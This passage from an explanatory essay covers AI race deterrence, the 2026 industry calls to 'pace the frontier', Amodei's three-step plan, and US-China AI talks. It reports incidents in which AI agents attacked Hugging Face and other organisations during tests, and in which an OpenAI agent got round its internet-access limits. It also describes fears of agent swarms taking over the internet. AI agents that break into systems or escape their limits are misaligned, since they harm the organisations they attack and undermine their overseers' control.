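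Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that the United States or China could get a decisive lead, because the two were probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that the most plausible route to dominance is AI that does all the research on its successors. If that happened, a lead of a few months might be enough. A rival would then have a motive for sabotage, but only those few months to notice, decide and act.

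The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to warn about superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM can work only if there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop before anyone builds a system smarter than people. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence could slow AI down but not halt it for good, because an attack on a data centre doesn't destroy what the researchers have learned, and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. They count this in its favour, since each side would be slowing the other instead of speeding itself up. But they worry that once developers learn to keep hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be very unstable.

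A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China is also hard to believe, because both have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the question with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly.

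China might not want to stop an American project. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the Perry World House collection that Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans go first, copy the results and use them better. They would then want spies in American laboratories much more than saboteurs. Mueller also notes that a victim may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening revenge. When an attack takes few resources, even a small chance of success may justify trying it.

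MAIM's deterrence also depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to sabotage, but every company and government wants to protect its data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. No such agreement exists for data centres, and few companies would willingly leave theirs open to hackers, who might be criminals rather than Chinese agents.

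Mueller has since recommended the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. The superpowers did something similar in the Cold War when they put missiles on submarines so that the missiles would survive an attack. But a data centre that survives can also go on training, so its resilience would not reassure a rival that fears superintelligence itself.

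## 2026: rival developers ask for a common slowdown

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise from its policy, so it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Competition explains the change better than indifference to safety does, because the new condition is about competitors, and in the same week Anthropic risked its government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms on weapons and surveillance.

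That condition resembles a result of the 2013 model of a race to superhuman AI, in which a leader that knows its rival is close takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also has the same drawback, since if several companies adopt it and none is far ahead, none has to pause, even when they would all prefer a common pause.

In the summer, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work without waiting for each other. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI stopped preparing its latest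 models for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models, and it shelved a release planned for October.

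So competition doesn't decide everything. But a company whose software has just broken into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and nervous customers, and it has much less reason to let a rival get ahead to prevent an accident that hasn't happened yet.

### A letter to Washington

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer and blogger Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now has his own company.

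They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), meaning progress across the most capable models of the time. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories worried about the combination of competitive pressure and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. The two are worse together than either is alone, because a company that hands more of its research to AI may pull ahead, and its rivals then have to do the same before anybody has checked whether it is safe.

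The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for much more, and no major laboratory complied. The 2026 letter requested tools rather than a stop, which probably helps to explain why people who run laboratories signed it. The request was also sensible, because companies can't keep to a common limit if nobody knows how to measure it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the prevailing view that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The day after the 2026 letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

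### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself. He wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

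Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
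3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. This step matters most for a race, because a company that can see its rival keeping a promise has less reason to break its own. But evaluators can't confirm that a company is keeping to a limit until someone sets one.

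Companies can't easily set it themselves because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to make an exception for such agreements. For the third step, he described four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause, which he considered unlikely. The levels in between include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles.

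Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that today's models are a gold mine, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about laboratory research. But the employees who signed in July, including Amodei, had complained that the tools for pacing did not exist, and governments could have started building them in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

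### What the rivals agreed to

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

None of this commits anyone to a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to match the one step a company can take alone, while Musk made no commitment. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step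 Plan*.

Holding back releases would do little about either of Amodei's concerns. OpenAI was testing the agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside the laboratories, where a company could use its best model to build the next one without releasing anything.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the exception. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes an essay from that August in which he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The delay is reasonable evidence that a company can be careful by itself, but only when it is willing to lose the time. If Meta kept going at full speed, the other developers would have to decide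 how far to let it catch up.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman did not invoke that promise in his answer to Amodei. OpenAI had not acted on it towards Anthropic, its closest rival, since both companies were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September. The circumstances were about as close to those in the Charter as one could expect. Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, was saying that AI had begun to improve itself, and Altman agreed with Amodei about the danger. But to keep the promise, OpenAI would have had to accept that Anthropic was ahead. A common slowdown is easier for OpenAI to accept because every developer keeps its place.

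### Slowing down without losing to China

Amodei wanted American companies to slow down and the American lead to grow. He wrote that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). To do this, he backed limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

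He had expressed this view in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and politics, where he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He hoped that chip controls would give America a lead, and suggested that if the lead were two years, American companies might spend six months of it on safety.

The actual lead is about a quarter of that. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind American ones. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said the lead is six to nine months and that "every month counts". If American companies stopped for six months while Chinese ones carried on as before, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to about two weeks.

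Chinese companies might slow down too, though, because they now learn from American models in several ways, such as distillation, published research and stolen secrets. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind American companies. According to the article, if the government limited American companies' computing power or their use of AI for research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they finished their models as fast as before but held them back for safety tests, the real gap might not shrink at all. For example, suppose that learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months. If each new American model then came out six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

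These are rough estimates, since nobody has seen how fast Chinese laboratories would progress without American ones to follow. But they weaken Sacks's argument, because a month of delay in America doesn't necessarily gain China a month. Unfortunately, of the two methods, the one that gives up less of the American lead doesn't affect research inside the laboratories.

The op-ed in The New Indian Express raises a different problem, using a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome of the model, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to take advantage. Amodei wants to prevent this with chip controls, but in the model the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. By the op-ed's count, Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence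 on sharing information about accidents with Beijing.

Chip controls may even make Chinese officials less willing to listen. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and keep China out of global governance, according to Alberto. Anthropic argues the opposite, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed once America has secured its advantage in computing power. Both views are partly right, because a country that is comfortably ahead can safely hold talks, but it also has to persuade the other side that the talks aren't meant to keep it behind. The Toda Peace Institute made a related criticism of Amodei's plans for a coalition of democracies, arguing that a catastrophic loss of control would also harm countries outside the coalition, and that a system that excludes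 much of the world will have difficulty checking compliance or being seen as legitimate.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting him decide what to do about it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow, and it was about to sell its shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf questioned whether companies should police themselves at all, whether or not Amodei was lying.

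The op-ed in The New Indian Express bases its suspicion on the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and use it for their own benefit. This fits some parts of the plan better than others. A trillion-dollar company can easily host a team of evaluators in its offices, but a small competitor may not be able to. A crackdown on distillation protects Anthropic's products as well as America's lead. But a limit on how fast the best models may improve restricts whoever has those models and gives everybody else time to catch up, so it would be a strange request if Amodei only wanted to entrench Anthropic.

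In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the companies might sincerely want a slowdown and still fail to achieve one. He described a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Companies might spend as much as 2.5% of America's national income on AI facilities and equipment the following year, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy.

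The situation Martin describes is closer to a trust dilemma than a real prisoner's dilemma, in which no assurance could help. If OpenAI and Anthropic are each willing to slow down once they can see the other doing it, evaluators inside both companies might provide enough assurance. The stock market could turn this back into a prisoner's dilemma by rewarding the company that races alone. Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which relieved some of the pressure on his company. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale and has had public shareholders since November.

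Measurement is a harder problem. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. A limit has to be expressed as a number, and it is hard to say how much better one model is than another. Governments could instead limit the computing power that goes into a model, but Amodei accepts that companies might find ways around such limits.

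Verifying a slowdown is harder still between countries. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside a San Francisco company could tell the difference, but China would have to let them into its own data centres. Amodei's first step could therefore make the second workable while doing very little for the third.

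### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He called fears about AI a "hoax", repeated that whoever wins AI wins, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

Trump's officials objected to a general rule, but they had already held back particular American models when they saw a specific danger. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune.

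On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. It did include Meta, whose head had just suggested that companies could regulate themselves.

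In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He now wanted a law and outlined five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The evaluators had taken two months to arrange, but the speed limits were still an outline and needed Congress and the president to agree.

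Amodei also defended Anthropic's place in the race. He believes in a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well attracts good staff and customers, so its rivals have to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take much more interest in that practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

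That mechanism may well spread better tests, but it is hard to see how it could spread a slower pace, because a company that slows down alone loses the lead that makes others copy it. Anthropic accepted this in its February policy. In the sequel, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the one the company dropped, which applied when its own safeguards weren't ready, because a company can easily go on believing that safety is possible while it builds something unsafe.

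### The talks with Beijing

Trump was more willing to talk to China than to restrain American companies. On 25 September, after he received President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are about machines far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term. The next day, the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and apart from the name their wording is very similar.

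The channel could be useful. If AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's got into Hugging Face, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack, as Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche and the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line. It also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought Trump could risk such talks because he was confident that America was ahead. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

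Bessent said in early November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). That would be a modest start on the tools the employees had asked for in July, although testing methods don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The agreement he described covers more than the promise about nuclear weapons that President Biden and Xi made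 in 2024, but it is vaguer, because "major" could exclude a single drone that picks its own target. In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi asked for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the passage Rediff quotes doesn't mention military decisions. Two days after the meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions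 on the technology China needs for advanced AI, and the Chinese commerce ministry was threatening to retaliate.
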